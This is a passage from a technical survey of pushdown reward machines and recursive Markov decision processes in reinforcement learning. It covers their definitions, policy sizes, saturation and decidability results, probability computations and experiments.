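If the machine makes exactly one move per event, as in the published algorithms, rewards always arrive and Γ is correct, but the claim about expressiveness fails. In the coloured-door task from the previous section, 40 doors in two colours allow 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion, and the machine must be in a different configuration after each because each requires a different way back. A machine with 100 control states and two counters that change by at most 1 per event can reach at most 100 × 41² = 168,100 configurations after 40 doors. A machine with more counters still fails on a long enough row of doors, because the number of configurations grows polynomially with the number of doors, while the number of colour sequences doubles with each door.

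## A stack in pushdown reward machines

One stack is enough for the coloured doors. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues define a reward machine with one stack. It can express more than a machine with one counter and less than a machine with two counters. A program can decide whether the machine's reward can be earned, which is impossible in general for machines with two counters.

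### The definition and a walk through a maze

A pushdown reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U, u₀ and F are the control states, the initial state and the final states, and Σ contains the possible sets of events. Γ is the finite set of symbols that the machine may put on its stack, and Z is the symbol that lies there at the start. The two functions work as follows:

- δᵤ takes the control state, the current set of events and the top symbol of the stack. It returns the next control state and a string of symbols that replaces the top symbol.
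- δᵣ takes the same three inputs and returns the reward.

Replacing "red" with "blue, red" pushes blue, and replacing "red" with the empty string pops red. Neither function can read below the top symbol. The machine may also make silent moves, but no ordinary move is allowed where a silent move is possible. Counting reward automata lack this rule.

The paper's main example is a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and then return to its starting cell by retracing its path. The label of each step contains the direction the agent chose, plus "treasure" or "start" when the agent enters one of those cells. On the way out, the machine pushes each direction onto the stack. On the way back, it pops one direction per step and checks that the agent moved in the opposite of the popped direction. For a treasure three steps away, the run looks like this.

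| Events | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | Z | |
| up | pushes "up" | up, Z | 0 |
| up | pushes "up" | up, up, Z | 0 |
| right, treasure | pushes "right", switches to the way home | right, up, up, Z | 0 |
| left | pops "right" | up, up, Z | 0 |
| down | pops "up" | up, Z | 0 |
| down, start | pops "up", moves to the success state | Z | 1 |

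A wrong direction on the way home earns −1 and leads to a failure state.

This machine checks that the agent reverses its actions, which doesn't always mean that it retraces its path. Under the published labelling, the agent's chosen direction is an event even if a wall blocks the move. If the agent walks into a wall above it on the way out, the machine pushes "up" and then requires "down" at the same spot on the way home, which may take the agent into a cell it has never visited.

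The machine also gives the reward when the agent enters the start with a correct pop, without checking that the stack is empty. The published diagram has no transition for an outward path that crosses the starting cell again. If an implementer fills this gap by pushing the direction as usual, an agent can go up, down, right to the treasure and left back to the start, and collect the reward with "down" and "up" still on the stack.

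The earlier version of *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* shows how to convert any counting reward automaton with one counter into a pushdown reward machine. The stack holds a bottom marker and, above it, one identical symbol per unit of the counter, so the counter is zero when the marker is on top. To subtract several units, the machine makes one silent move per unit and gives the reward on the last one. But the paper's definition of the product counts only the reward of the move that reads the event, so taken literally, it drops any reward due on a subtracting step. Giving the reward on the reading move instead fixes this.

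### How many stacks a policy has to tell apart

In the product, a state consists of an environment state, a control state and the entire contents of the stack. The stack holds about one symbol per step, so storing it takes little memory. A tabular policy takes much more, because it needs a separate row for every stack that can occur.

Varricchione and colleagues therefore define two kinds of policy. A full-stack policy chooses its action from the environment state, the control state and the whole stack. A top-k policy uses the same two states but only the top k symbols of the stack. In both cases the machine keeps the whole stack and uses it to compute rewards.

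In an episode of n steps, the stack never holds more than n·m·(e + 1) symbols, where m is the largest number of symbols that one move can add and e is the largest number of consecutive silent moves that push symbols.

- A full-stack policy is larger than a policy over environment and control states by a factor of order |Γ| to the power n·m·(e + 1). If there is only one stack symbol, the factor is of order n·m·(e + 1).
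- For a top-k policy the factor is of order |Γ|ᵏ, or k if there is only one symbol. It does not depend on the length of the episode.
- For every task that a deterministic context-free language can describe, some counting reward automaton encodes the task with a factor no worse than that of the full-stack policy.
- For at least one such task, every counting reward automaton has a factor of order 2ⁿ or more, however many counters it has.

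The task in the last theorem is the marked palindrome, which consists of a string of zeros and ones, a marker, and the same string backwards. This task is the coloured-door task with two colours and a bell, and the proof uses the same counting of configurations.

In the maze there are four directions, each step pushes one symbol, and there are no silent moves. For an episode of 20 steps the number of possible stacks is

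1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4²⁰ = (4²¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,466,015,503,701

for every pair of environment state and control state. A top-1 policy distinguishes five cases, namely the four directions and the empty stack.

The large figure is a loose upper bound. An agent that has walked more than ten steps out cannot get home within the task's 20 steps, so only the 1,398,101 stacks with at most ten directions can still lead to the reward, and walls rule out many of those. But a learner that doesn't know this will also reach longer stacks, and even a million rows per cell is a lot for a 20-step task.

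### When the top of the stack is enough

In the maze, the top symbol gives the agent's next direction, and the symbols below it don't matter until they reach the top. In other tasks, it helps to see more of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues describe an agent whose stack lists the rooms it has to clean, each of which needs different supplies from a storage room. An agent that sees only the next room has to go back to the storage room each time, while one that sees the whole list can fetch everything at once.

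They propose a test for whether the top k symbols are enough. The designer runs value iteration on the full product, then groups its states by environment state, control state and top k symbols. If all states within each group have the same value and the same set of best actions, the best top-k policy does as well as the best full-stack policy.

Value iteration converges on this product in theory, because rewards are bounded and the discount factor shrinks the remaining error in each sweep, however many states there are. But a computer cannot complete even one sweep, because the stack has no maximum size and the product has infinitely many states. The paper suggests capping the stack at the greatest length that an episode allows. The test then works, but it has to go through all the stacks that the top-k policy was supposed to avoid. In the 20-step maze, there are up to 1.47 trillion stacks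 per pair of environment and control state.

The condition is also stricter than it has to be, and the maze fails it. Suppose the treasure lies two cells to the right of the start. One agent reaches it by walking right, right, and another by walking right, up, down, right. Both have "right" on top of the stack and should now go left. The first is two steps from its reward and the second is four, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the values are 0.9 and 0.729. The condition would therefore reject an adequate policy. The proof only needs some action that is best for every stack in the group, so comparing best actions would be enough.

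The earlier version of the paper contains an experiment, PaintWorld, in which the agent needs to see more than the top of the stack to choose the best action. At the start of an episode, the machine pushes one to five paint symbols, one for each stain. The agent can request one to five units of soap at a time, and a request for i units costs i/(i + 1). One large request costs less than several small ones (five units cost 0.83 at once and 2.5 one at a time), so the best action is to request exactly as many units as there are stains.

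An agent that sees only the top symbol cannot tell one stain from five. If surplus soap goes to waste, its best fixed request is five units, with a penalty of 0.83 per episode, while an agent that sees the whole stack averages 0.71. Five agents, which saw between one and five symbols, trained for 500 episodes each. The more symbols an agent saw, the better it did, and only the one that saw all five reached the optimum. A designer has no reason to restrict the view here, because with a single stack symbol and at most five stains, the full table is tiny.

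### Counterfactual updates from stacks already seen

The earlier version of the paper left counterfactual updates to future work, but the published version includes an algorithm for them. The algorithm cannot loop over all possible stacks, so it keeps a set of those that have occurred during training. After each real step, it makes one counterfactual update for every combination of a control state and a stack in this set. Bester and colleagues suggested a similar restriction to observed values for counters.

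The computation per step now depends on how many different stacks the agent has produced. If an agent in the maze has produced 10,000, each further step triggers 20,000 updates, because every stack is updated once for the outward state and once for the homeward state.

### Experiments with and without the whole stack

The discrete experiments use Q-learning, with or without counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues paused training at intervals to run ten test episodes, and they report the median reward, scaled between −1 and 1.

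The letter grid comes from the work on counting reward automata, with one change: each visit to the A cell turns it into B with probability one half. Four agents used the stack, seeing either all of it or only its top symbol, and learning with or without counterfactual updates. Two more used the counting automaton, one with these updates and one without. The two stack agents with counterfactual updates learned fastest. The counting agent with these updates and the top-symbol agent without them also reached the best performance. Without counterfactual updates, the full-stack agent and the counting agent lagged far behind and had not caught up when training ended.

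This result fits the theorems, because with one kind of letter to count, a stack and a counter have the same number of configurations. Like the earlier experiments on this grid, this one hardly tests counting, because the agent needs more than five A's in only one episode out of 32.

The mazes separate the machines more clearly.

| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack, top symbol only | solved | solved | solved |
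| Whole stack | solved | failed | failed |
| Stack with counterfactual updates | solved | timed out | timed out |
| Counting automaton | solved | failed | failed |
| Counting automaton with counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

Episodes ended after a maximum number of steps or when a real-time limit ran out, and the time limit determined several of these results. The stack agents with counterfactual updates encountered too many different stacks. For the two plain stack agents, the result was the same in a variant with several treasures, where the agent has to return to a safe location after each one. The top-1 agent learned the task in both a 10×10 and a 20×20 maze, while the full-stack agent learned it in neither.

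The counting automaton stores the path as a number in base 4, with up as 0, down as 1, left as 2 and right as 3. At step i, counting from 0, it adds 4ⁱ times the direction's value, so the path up, up, right becomes 0 + 0 + 3 × 16 = 48. If the twentieth step is also to the right, the automaton has to add 3 × 4¹⁹ = 824,633,720,832. One transition can only add a fixed constant, so adding 4 at a time takes about 206 billion transitions for a single step of the agent, whereas the stack needs one push. Varricchione and colleagues blame this exponential growth for the failures in the larger mazes. Counterfactual updates add to the problem, because the number of counter values to loop over also grows exponentially.

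A better encoding, such as four counters that hold five steps each, would keep every value below 1,024 on a 20-step path. But with a fixed number of counters, the values still grow exponentially as the path gets longer. The slowness also comes more from the definition of a counting automaton than from the hardware, since an ordinary processor can multiply by 4 and add a digit in a couple of instructions, but the automaton isn't allowed to.

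In DeliverWorld, the agent delivers parcels on a 20×20 grid. An event at the start fixes a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store, and several locations may have the same type. Knowing the next two destinations can therefore help, since the nearest mall may be far from every clothing store. Besides the two kinds of Q-learning, the experiment includes a hierarchical method. A higher-level policy chooses the next subtask, and lower-level policies, which see only the top stack symbol, carry it out.

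With eight deliveries in both training and testing, all agents with counterfactual updates learned the task reliably, as did the plain top-1 agent and the hierarchical agents that saw one or two stack symbols. The hierarchical agent that saw the whole stack was less consistent, and the plain full-stack agent stayed at −1 throughout. Among the plain Q-learning agents, only the full-stack agent is certain to reach an optimal policy eventually, but its Q-table has too many rows to fill in the time available.

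In the other variant, which included only top-1 and top-2 agents, the agents trained on four deliveries and were tested on eight. Those with counterfactual updates mastered the longer task fairly quickly, and the hierarchical ones did so by the end of training. The plain Q-learning agents did not, although their rewards were still rising. Looking only at the top of the stack is an advantage in this test, because a stack of eight destinations then looks the same as a stack of four.

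WaterWorld is a continuous environment with moving balls. The agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and for each one the machine pushes a symbol onto its stack that records whether the number is even or odd. The agent then has to keep touching balls numbered 0 or 1, depending on the top symbol, until the stack is empty. All agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard deep-learning method. One had the machine and saw the top stack symbol, one had no machine, and one had no machine but used a recurrent neural network, which can learn to remember past events.

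On a 17×17 map, the agent with the machine very quickly learned the task. The recurrent agent improved but remained erratic, and the agent with neither the machine nor recurrence improved only near the end. On a 20×20 map, the agent with the machine was the only one to learn anything, and it succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode.

The comparison shows that being told the state of the task helps a great deal, but it is little evidence about the stack itself. There are four even and four odd balls, so at most 251 stacks can occur in each phase, and a finite reward machine with about 500 states could have replaced the pushdown machine. A recurrent network has to learn from rewards alone what the machine's designer wrote down in advance. Counterfactual updates cannot work with this training method, which requires experience from the current policy. The team tried them with another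 method, but the run hit the server's time limit and they do not report the results.

### Searching an infinite product by saturation

The product with a stack is infinite, so the graph search for earnable rewards might never finish. A finite search is possible because symbols below the top of the stack cannot affect the machine until it removes the top symbol. It is therefore enough to know, for each of the finitely many combinations of a control state p, a top symbol A and a control state q, whether the machine can start in p with A on top and reach q with A removed.

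A saturation algorithm answers them all together. As an example, let the environment have one state, in which red and blue doors are always available. Red doors lock behind the agent, so it can never go back through one. The agent has to go out through at least one door, ring the bell and return through the same colours in reverse. The product has two control states, O for the way out and H for the way home, and the relevant moves are these:

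- In O, going through a door pushes R or B.
- In O with R or B on top, the bell changes the state to H and leaves the stack alone.
- In H with B on top, going back through a blue door pops B.
- In H with Z on top, the reward is due.

The algorithm maintains a finite automaton that reads stacks from the top down and has states O, H and an accepting state f. A configuration is good if the automaton, started in the configuration's control state, can read the whole stack and finish in f. The automaton starts with a single arrow, from H to f on Z, so the only good configuration is the one in which the reward is due. The algorithm then applies one rule until it adds no new arrows. If the machine can go from p to q by replacing the top stack symbol A with a string w, and the automaton can read w from q and end in s, the algorithm adds an arrow from p to s on A.

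1. In H, going back through a blue door replaces B with nothing and stays in H. Reading nothing from H ends in H, so the algorithm adds an arrow from H to H on B.
2. In O with B on top, the bell leads to H and keeps B. From H, B leads to H, so the algorithm adds an arrow from O to H on B.
3. In O with Z on top, a blue door replaces Z with B, Z. From O, B leads to H, and from there Z leads to f, so the algorithm adds an arrow from O to f on Z.

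No more arrows can be added. The arrow from O on Z means that the starting configuration is good, so the reward can be earned. No arrow is labelled R, so a single red door puts the reward out of reach, whatever the agent does for the rest of the episode. The four arrows describe infinitely many configurations and show the designer where the reward can still be earned and where it cannot. The procedure must stop, because two control states, three symbols and three destinations allow at most 18 arrows.

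Carayol and Hague (2014), in *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems*, credit Büchi with the first proof that a finite automaton can describe the reachable stacks, though his procedure took exponential time. Caucal found the first polynomial algorithm. It uses saturation, which they trace back to Benois. Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler (1997) were among those who brought the method to model checking. An efficient version runs in time of order |Q|²·|Δ|, where Q is the set of control states and Δ the set of moves, assuming that each move replaces the top symbol with at most two symbols. Any system can be converted to this form with a linear increase in size, according to the lecture slides *LTL Model Checking of Pushdown Systems*.

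In the 20×20 maze, the 400 cells and two live machine states give 800 control states. Four actions and five possible top symbols bring the number of moves to 16,000, and the bound is about ten billion, ignoring constant factors. This is far more than the finite search needed, but a computer can manage it. The bound does not depend on the length of the episode.

Carayol and Hague also describe tools that apply saturation to programs, where the stack records which procedures are waiting for others to return. The best known is Moped, which also has a version for Java. The number of control states is exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables, and designers of rewards would face the same problem if the environment state consisted of many such variables. Moped can represent many combinations of values in one compact data structure, which makes some of these systems manageable.

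Knowing that a reward can be earned may still be of little use to a learner. One can construct a behaviour that earns the reward from the saturated automaton, but even the shortest one may be exponentially long. Suppose a machine has stack symbols A₀ to A₂₀ and silently replaces each Aᵢ with two copies of Aᵢ₋₁, except that A₀ is removed when the agent delivers a coffee. If the machine starts with A₂₀ and gives a reward when the stack is empty, the agent must deliver 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coffees to earn its first reward. Saturation takes very little computation to show that this reward can be earned, because it ignores the episode's time limit.

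It also treats the environment's random choices as though the agent could make them. Checking whether the agent can secure the reward whatever the environment does means solving a two-player game. Saturation extends to such games, but Carayol and Hague's algorithm takes exponential time. The theory of recursive decision processes covers how likely the agent is to succeed.

### Deciding whether two stack machines are equivalent

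To check whether two finite machines are equivalent, one can run them side by side. With two stack machines, this method has to search through pairs of stacks, and the search may never end. Whether any algorithm could decide equivalence for deterministic stack machines was a famous open problem until Sénizergues proved that one exists.

His result carries over to rewards when each event and its reward are merged into one symbol, as for one-counter machines. We then need to decide whether two machines permit the same sequences of symbols. Jančar (2010), in *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*, calls this trace equivalence and proves that it is decidable.

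The general strategy is to calculate, from the description of the machines, a number of steps within which two configurations must behave differently if they ever do. It is then enough to compare them up to that point. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (Jančar, 2018) calculates such a limit explicitly for a more general problem. Its proof replaces an argument that ran two procedures in parallel, each of which could settle only one of the two possible answers.

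Deciding whether two deterministic pushdown automata are equivalent has a best known complexity upper bound of TOWER. This class allows running times that are towers of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows with the size of the input. The best known lower bound is only that the problem is at least as hard as any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm. So nobody has shown that equivalence is hard to check in practice, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to check it in a reasonable time.

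According to Löding's *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014), it is decidable whether the language of a deterministic pushdown automaton is regular. In principle, a program could therefore tell a designer whether a specification needs its stack or whether a finite reward machine would do. For specifications over infinite sequences, the decidability of both regularity and equivalence was still open in 2014.

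### Inclusion and the trouble with two stacks

Inclusion is undecidable because it is already undecidable for one counter, and a counter is a stack with a single symbol above the bottom marker. *A Note on Limited Pushdown Alphabets in Stateless Deterministic Pushdown Automata* (2012) points out that inclusion is undecidable even for machines with no control state beyond the stack, although a polynomial-time algorithm decides equivalence for them. A designer can therefore check whether a revised reward is the same as the old one, but no general method can confirm that it rewards nothing new.

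A pushdown reward machine can still be checked against any property that a finite automaton can check. Suppose the designer wants to be sure that a maze reward never goes to an agent that has broken a vase. A two-state machine can remember whether a vase has broken. Pairing its states with the control states of the pushdown machine gives a machine that still has only one stack, so saturation can decide whether any behaviour both breaks a vase and earns the reward. For formulas of linear temporal logic over infinite runs, *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems*, by Esparza, Hansel and colleagues, gives an algorithm whose running time is cubic in the size of the pushdown system and in the size of an automaton for the negated formula.

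No algorithm can decide in general whether an agent can earn two pushdown rewards in the same episode. Suppose the agent's actions spell out the run of a Turing machine as a series of snapshots of its tape, with every other snapshot written backwards. One reward machine pushes the first snapshot onto its stack and pops it while reading the second, checking that the second follows correctly from the first. It does the same with the third and fourth, and so on. Another reward machine compares the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. Each gives a reward at the end if all its comparisons succeeded. The agent can earn both rewards only by spelling out a correct run that halts, so deciding whether it can do so would solve the halting problem.

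The sum of two pushdown rewards needs a machine with two stacks so, as with one-counter rewards, a designer who has checked each reward separately has no general way to check their sum. An exception is when both machines push on the same events and pop on the same events, as visibly pushdown languages require.

Programs with several threads raise the same problem, because each thread has its own stack, and Carayol and Hague survey ways to get partial answers. One is to limit the number of switches between threads. Reachability is then decidable, and saturation can decide it. This method is good at finding software errors, because most of them appear after a few switches. For a pair of rewards, it would mean searching only for behaviours that switch between the two stacks at most, say, ten times. Such a search can find a way to earn both rewards, but if it finds nothing, there may still be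 a way that takes more than ten switches.

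## Best probability of reward with a stack: recursive decision processes

Saturation shows whether an agent can earn a pushdown reward at all, but it does not distinguish an action that succeeds once in a million tries from one that always succeeds. Computing the best probability of reward requires a model with both a stack and probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis define such a model, the recursive MDP, in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, mainly to analyse programs whose procedures call one another and make random choices.

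### Components, boxes and exits

A recursive MDP is a finite collection of components. Each component is a small MDP with three extra kinds of parts:

- Entries are the nodes where a run through the component can start.
- Exits are the nodes where it ends.
- Boxes stand for calls. Each box refers to some component, possibly the one that contains the box. It has a call port for every entry of that component and a return port for every exit.

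When a run reaches a call port, the box goes onto a call stack and the run continues at the matching entry of the called component. When the run reaches an exit, the top box comes off the stack and the run continues at that box's return port for that exit. If the stack is empty when the run reaches an exit, the process terminates. The main question is how likely the process is to terminate at a chosen exit under the best policy.

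### Turning a stack machine into a recursive MDP

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) connect this model to reward specifications in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, writing that "any context-free requirement over finite-state MDPs can be captured using general RMDPs" (recursive MDPs). In their example, a robot must reach a target without ever draining its battery. Charging by one unit calls a component and using one unit returns from it, so the height of the call stack is the battery level. In the earlier version of *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione and colleagues point out that the remark about context-free requirements comes without a formal argument, and they leave a formal link to future research.

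For a deterministic pushdown reward machine that gives one reward and then stops, the construction is fairly direct. A pair is an environment state s together with a control state u. The recursive decision process has one component for each stack symbol. The component for symbol A covers the part of an episode from when A comes to the top of the stack until the machine removes it.

1. At a pair (s, u), the agent chooses an action and the environment moves to s′. The machine reads the events of this step and the top symbol A, and moves to u′.
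2. If the machine leaves the stack alone, the run continues at (s′, u′) in the same component.
3. If the machine pushes B, the run enters a box for the component of B at the entry (s′, u′). Once that box returns at some pair (s″, u″), A is on top again, and the run continues from there.
4. If the machine pops A, the run leaves through the exit (s′, u′).
5. If the machine gives the reward, the run leaves through a special exit called "paid". Every "paid" return port leads straight to the "paid" exit of the component around it, so the run unwinds the whole call stack.

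Silent moves become steps without a choice, and replacing A with a different symbol becomes a call to that symbol's component followed by an exit. The best probability of reward equals the best probability of terminating at "paid".

The exits must record the pair because the rest of the episode depends on it. If the machine can pop B both in a state that means "vase intact" and in one that means "vase broken", the component of B needs at least two exits. It also needs several if the agent can be in different cells when the pop happens. In the 20×20 maze of the previous section, the machine pops on the way home, when the agent may be in any of 400 cells, so a component can have about 400 exits. A component has a single exit only if every pop leads to the same pair and the reward arrives exactly when the stack becomes empty.

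The number of exits determines what an algorithm can find out:

| Question about the best probability | One exit per component | Several exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it above 0? | polynomial time | polynomial time, by saturation |
| Is it exactly 1? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Is it at least p? | PSPACE | undecidable |
| What is it, to within a given error? | polynomial time | no algorithm exists |

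### One exit and a courier's parcels

Suppose a courier starts at a depot with one parcel. The machine keeps one stack symbol per parcel and gives the reward when none are left. On the town road, the courier delivers a parcel with probability 0.4, and otherwise returns with it and a new one. On the river road, the courier delivers a parcel with probability 0.65, and otherwise loses all of them, which ends the episode without a reward. Every trip that doesn't end the episode returns the courier to the depot, and the machine has only one control state, so there is one exit.

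Let x be the best probability of getting rid of one parcel and everything that comes with it. After a failed trip on the town road, the courier has to get rid of two parcels, one after the other, which happens with probability x². Hence

x = max(0.4 + 0.6x², 0.65).

The smallest solution is x = 2/3, so the town road is better, even though a single trip on the river road is more likely to succeed. As in the vase example, x = 1 also solves the equation but is not the correct value.

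Etessami and Yannakakis prove that, for every recursive MDP with one exit per component, the best probabilities of success are the smallest solution of a system with one equation per node. A random step contributes a weighted average and a choice contributes a maximum, as in finite MDPs. A call contributes the probability that the called component returns times the probability of success from the return port. Some optimal policy always takes the same action at the same node, whatever is on the stack, because the only goal inside a component is to reach its exit.

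Because of the products, the best probability can be irrational even if every probability in the model is rational. Comparing it with a given p is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is below a given bound. Nobody has shown that this problem is in NP.

Value iteration can also approximate the solution, but it can be very slow. If both outcomes on the town road had probability 0.5 and the river road were closed, the equation would be x = 0.5 + 0.5x², whose only solution is 1. Value iteration from 0 is still about 0.002 short after 1,000 sweeps, while Newton's method comes within 0.001 in ten steps. According to Etessami and Yannakakis, value iteration needs a doubly exponential number of sweeps in the worst case to get even one binary digit right. They and Alistair Stewart later generalised Newton's method to equations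 with maxima and obtained a polynomial-time approximation algorithm. The tool PReMo implements value iteration for one-exit models.

### Several exits and a program on the stack

With several exits, the agent can write instructions on the stack and then have them carried out with random outcomes. This can be explained with a probabilistic finite automaton, a finite automaton in which each letter triggers a random move between states, so each word has some probability of leading to an accepting state.

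Take such an automaton and build an environment with two phases. In the writing phase, each action is a letter, and the reward machine pushes it. In the running phase, the agent has no choices left. At every step the environment rolls a die, and the machine pops a letter and changes its control state according to the letter and the roll. When only the bottom marker remains, it gives the reward if the control state is accepting. The machine is deterministic, because all the randomness comes from the die. The best probability of reward is the highest acceptance probability that any word can reach or approach. (The stack reverses the order, so the agent spells the word backwards.)

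No algorithm can compute this number or even estimate it. Etessami and Yannakakis build on a result of Madani, Hanks and Condon, who turn any two-counter program into a probabilistic automaton. The automaton accepts some word with probability close to 1 if the program halts, and accepts every word with probability close to 0 if it never halts. In the halting case, the successful word repeats the program's run many times, and the automaton randomly checks the counter values. An algorithm that could tell a best probability of 0.99 from one of 0.01 would therefore solve the halting problem. This holds even if the number of exits stays below a fixed constant, and even if no component makes another call after one has returned, as is the case in the maze and in the writing and running phases.

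Asking only whether the best probability is exactly 1 does not make the problem easier. The proof places the gamble inside a courier problem, where each success delivers a parcel and each failure adds one. If the gamble succeeds with probability greater than 1/2, the courier delivers everything with probability 1. If it succeeds with probability at most δ, for a small δ, the courier delivers everything with probability at most δ/(1 − δ).

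One-exit components avoid this because the control state is the same after every pop, so the result of one die roll cannot affect what happens at the next letter.

But a one-exit model is tractable only for questions about termination. Etessami and Yannakakis give a fixed finite-state rule for which no algorithm can even approximate the best probability that a run of a one-exit model obeys it. In the proof, they merge all exits of a component into one. After each return, the agent has to declare which of the old exits the run came through, and the rule rejects the run as soon as a declaration is false. To succeed, the agent must then behave exactly as in the original model with several exits. A designer who uses saturation can add a condition such as "and no vase breaks" to any earnability check, but with probabilities, doing so can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

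Rewards that arrive before the stack is empty also cause difficulties. In a one-exit model, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a given node with probability 1, whatever is on the stack. Deciding whether policies can come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it was an open problem when Etessami and Yannakakis wrote. For example, suppose the agent may add as many coins to a pile as it likes. Once it stops, the environment tosses them one at a time, and the agent gets the reward if at least one shows heads. With n coins the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so one more coin is always better and there is no best policy.

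A deterministic policy that ignores the stack always fails here, since it either never adds a coin or never stops. A randomised policy that adds another coin with probability 0.99 each time succeeds about 98% of the time without looking at the pile. The top-k policies of the previous section can be randomised, so this example is a much weaker objection to them than to deterministic policies.

### One counter instead of a stack

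A counter can store a number but not an arbitrary word, so the agent cannot use it to write a program of the kind above. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2009) study MDPs with one counter in *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes*. These MDPs correspond to recursive MDPs with a single box, which may still have several exits.

If the agent only has to bring the counter to zero, in any state, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the best probability is 1. If it is, some policy achieves it without looking at the counter's value. If it is less than 1, the best policy may depend on the value, and *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (2011) gives an example with no optimal policy. Brázdil and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can compare the best probability with a given p, but Etessami and Yannakakis report in their survey of later work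 that it can be approximated. Deciding whether the agent can empty the counter with probability 1 is harder if an opponent controls part of the environment, and *One-Counter Stochastic Games* (2010) shows that this problem is in both NP and coNP.

Rewards usually depend on more than whether a counter reaches zero. For example, "Deliver as many coffees as you collected letters, and finish in the office" requires the counter to reach zero in a particular state. Deciding whether some policy achieves this with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard, and Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for it. The coin game is also a problem of this kind, because a counter can hold the number of coins and must reach zero in the state "heads seen".

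Earlier work in queueing theory avoided these difficulties by capping the counter. Brázdil and colleagues warn that this can change the model's behaviour radically. On the town road, for example, the courier gets rid of all parcels with probability 2/3. If the machine ignores new parcels above a maximum of 1,000, the probability becomes 1, because the number of parcels can no longer grow without limit. Clipping the counters of a counting reward automaton can have the same effect if episodes have no time limit.

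### What an agent can learn

Hahn and colleagues study learning in recursive MDPs, where every step gives a reward and the goal is to maximize the expected total reward. They assume the process is proper, meaning that it terminates after a finite expected number of steps under every policy. Even so, no algorithm can decide whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given amount.

The best value can be approximated under stronger assumptions. The expected number of steps must stay bounded even if the transition probabilities change slightly, the expected stack height must fall at a known rate, and the total reward must have a known bound. The best value is then PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct), so an agent can estimate it to any desired accuracy and confidence from a finite amount of experience. The agent first estimates the transition probabilities, then cuts off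 all runs after a calculated number of steps and solves the resulting finite MDP. Discounting automatically satisfies the conditions on the stack and the reward.

This does not contradict the impossibility result for several exits, which relies on an agent that can write a word of any length without penalty. If every policy has to end soon, writing a long word becomes risky. The finite MDP can be enormous, and Hahn and colleagues do not claim that the method is efficient in general, but they prove efficiency for one exit, given a bound on the expected number of steps.

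### Recursive Q-learning

Recursive Q-learning, a practical algorithm for recursive decision processes, replaces the stack with a list of numbers. The list v has one entry for each exit of the current component, giving the reward that the agent expects after leaving through that exit. The best behaviour is the same for any two stacks with the same list, so the Q-table has entries q(s, v, a) and does not include the stack.

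When a run enters a box, the algorithm stores the old list and replaces it with the current estimates for the return ports. It restores the old list when the run returns. It also subtracts the smallest entry from every entry in the new list, and adds that amount back in the update. Exits worth 50 and 44 thus give the same list, (6, 0), as exits worth 30 and 24, since only the difference affects which exit the agent should aim for.

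Unlike the top k symbols, such a list contains information about the whole stack. But it needs an entry for every exit, so the 400-cell maze would need a list of up to 400 numbers.

Hahn and colleagues prove convergence in two cases. If the environment is deterministic and proper, the table reaches the optimal values with a learning rate of 1 for any number of exits. If a proper model has one exit per component, the single entry of the list is always 0 after the subtraction, and the table shrinks to ordinary entries q(s, a). The update for a call then adds the value of the called component to the value of the return port. This version converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning, with learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Hahn and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for random environments with several exits,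 which include most products with a pushdown reward machine.

### Three experiments

Each experiment compares ten runs of recursive Q-learning with ten runs of a standard method that treats calls and returns as ordinary steps and has no access to the stack.

In the first, an agent decides how to run a computing task. Running it in one piece costs 8. Splitting it into three parts costs 0.5, and so does combining the results. A fast server charges 1 per part but crashes with probability 0.4, after which the part has to run again. A reliable server charges 1.5 and is interrupted with probability 0.3, for which the agent receives 0.2. The interrupt routine costs 0.01 and is itself interrupted with probability 0.3, in which case two routines have to run.

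The optimal policy always uses the reliable server and never incurs the cost of a higher priority. If h is the expected cost of an interrupt, the recursion gives h = 0.01 + 0.3 · 2h, so h = 0.025. Each part then has an expected cost of 1.5 + 0.3 · (0.025 − 0.2) = 1.4475, and the whole task has an expected cost of 1 + 3 · 1.4475 = 5.3425, the figure Hahn and colleagues report. Using only the fast server would cost 6. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the optimal policy, while ordinary Q-learning oscillated around a worse one.

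The second experiment is a cave with infinitely many levels of two alternating types. The agent has fallen in, loses 1 per step, and needs climbing equipment that lies on one type of level. Traps drop it one level deeper with probability 0.5. The best policy walks over the traps to reach the equipment sooner, although this can lead arbitrarily deep. Recursive Q-learning learned this policy, while ordinary Q-learning did not improve. This is probably because the total penalty for leaving the cave depends on the depth. An ordinary table mixes very different penalties in the entry for one cell, whereas the recursive entry covers only the way out of the current level. Although this model has one exit, the convergence theorem does not cover the listed fixed learning rate of 0.2.

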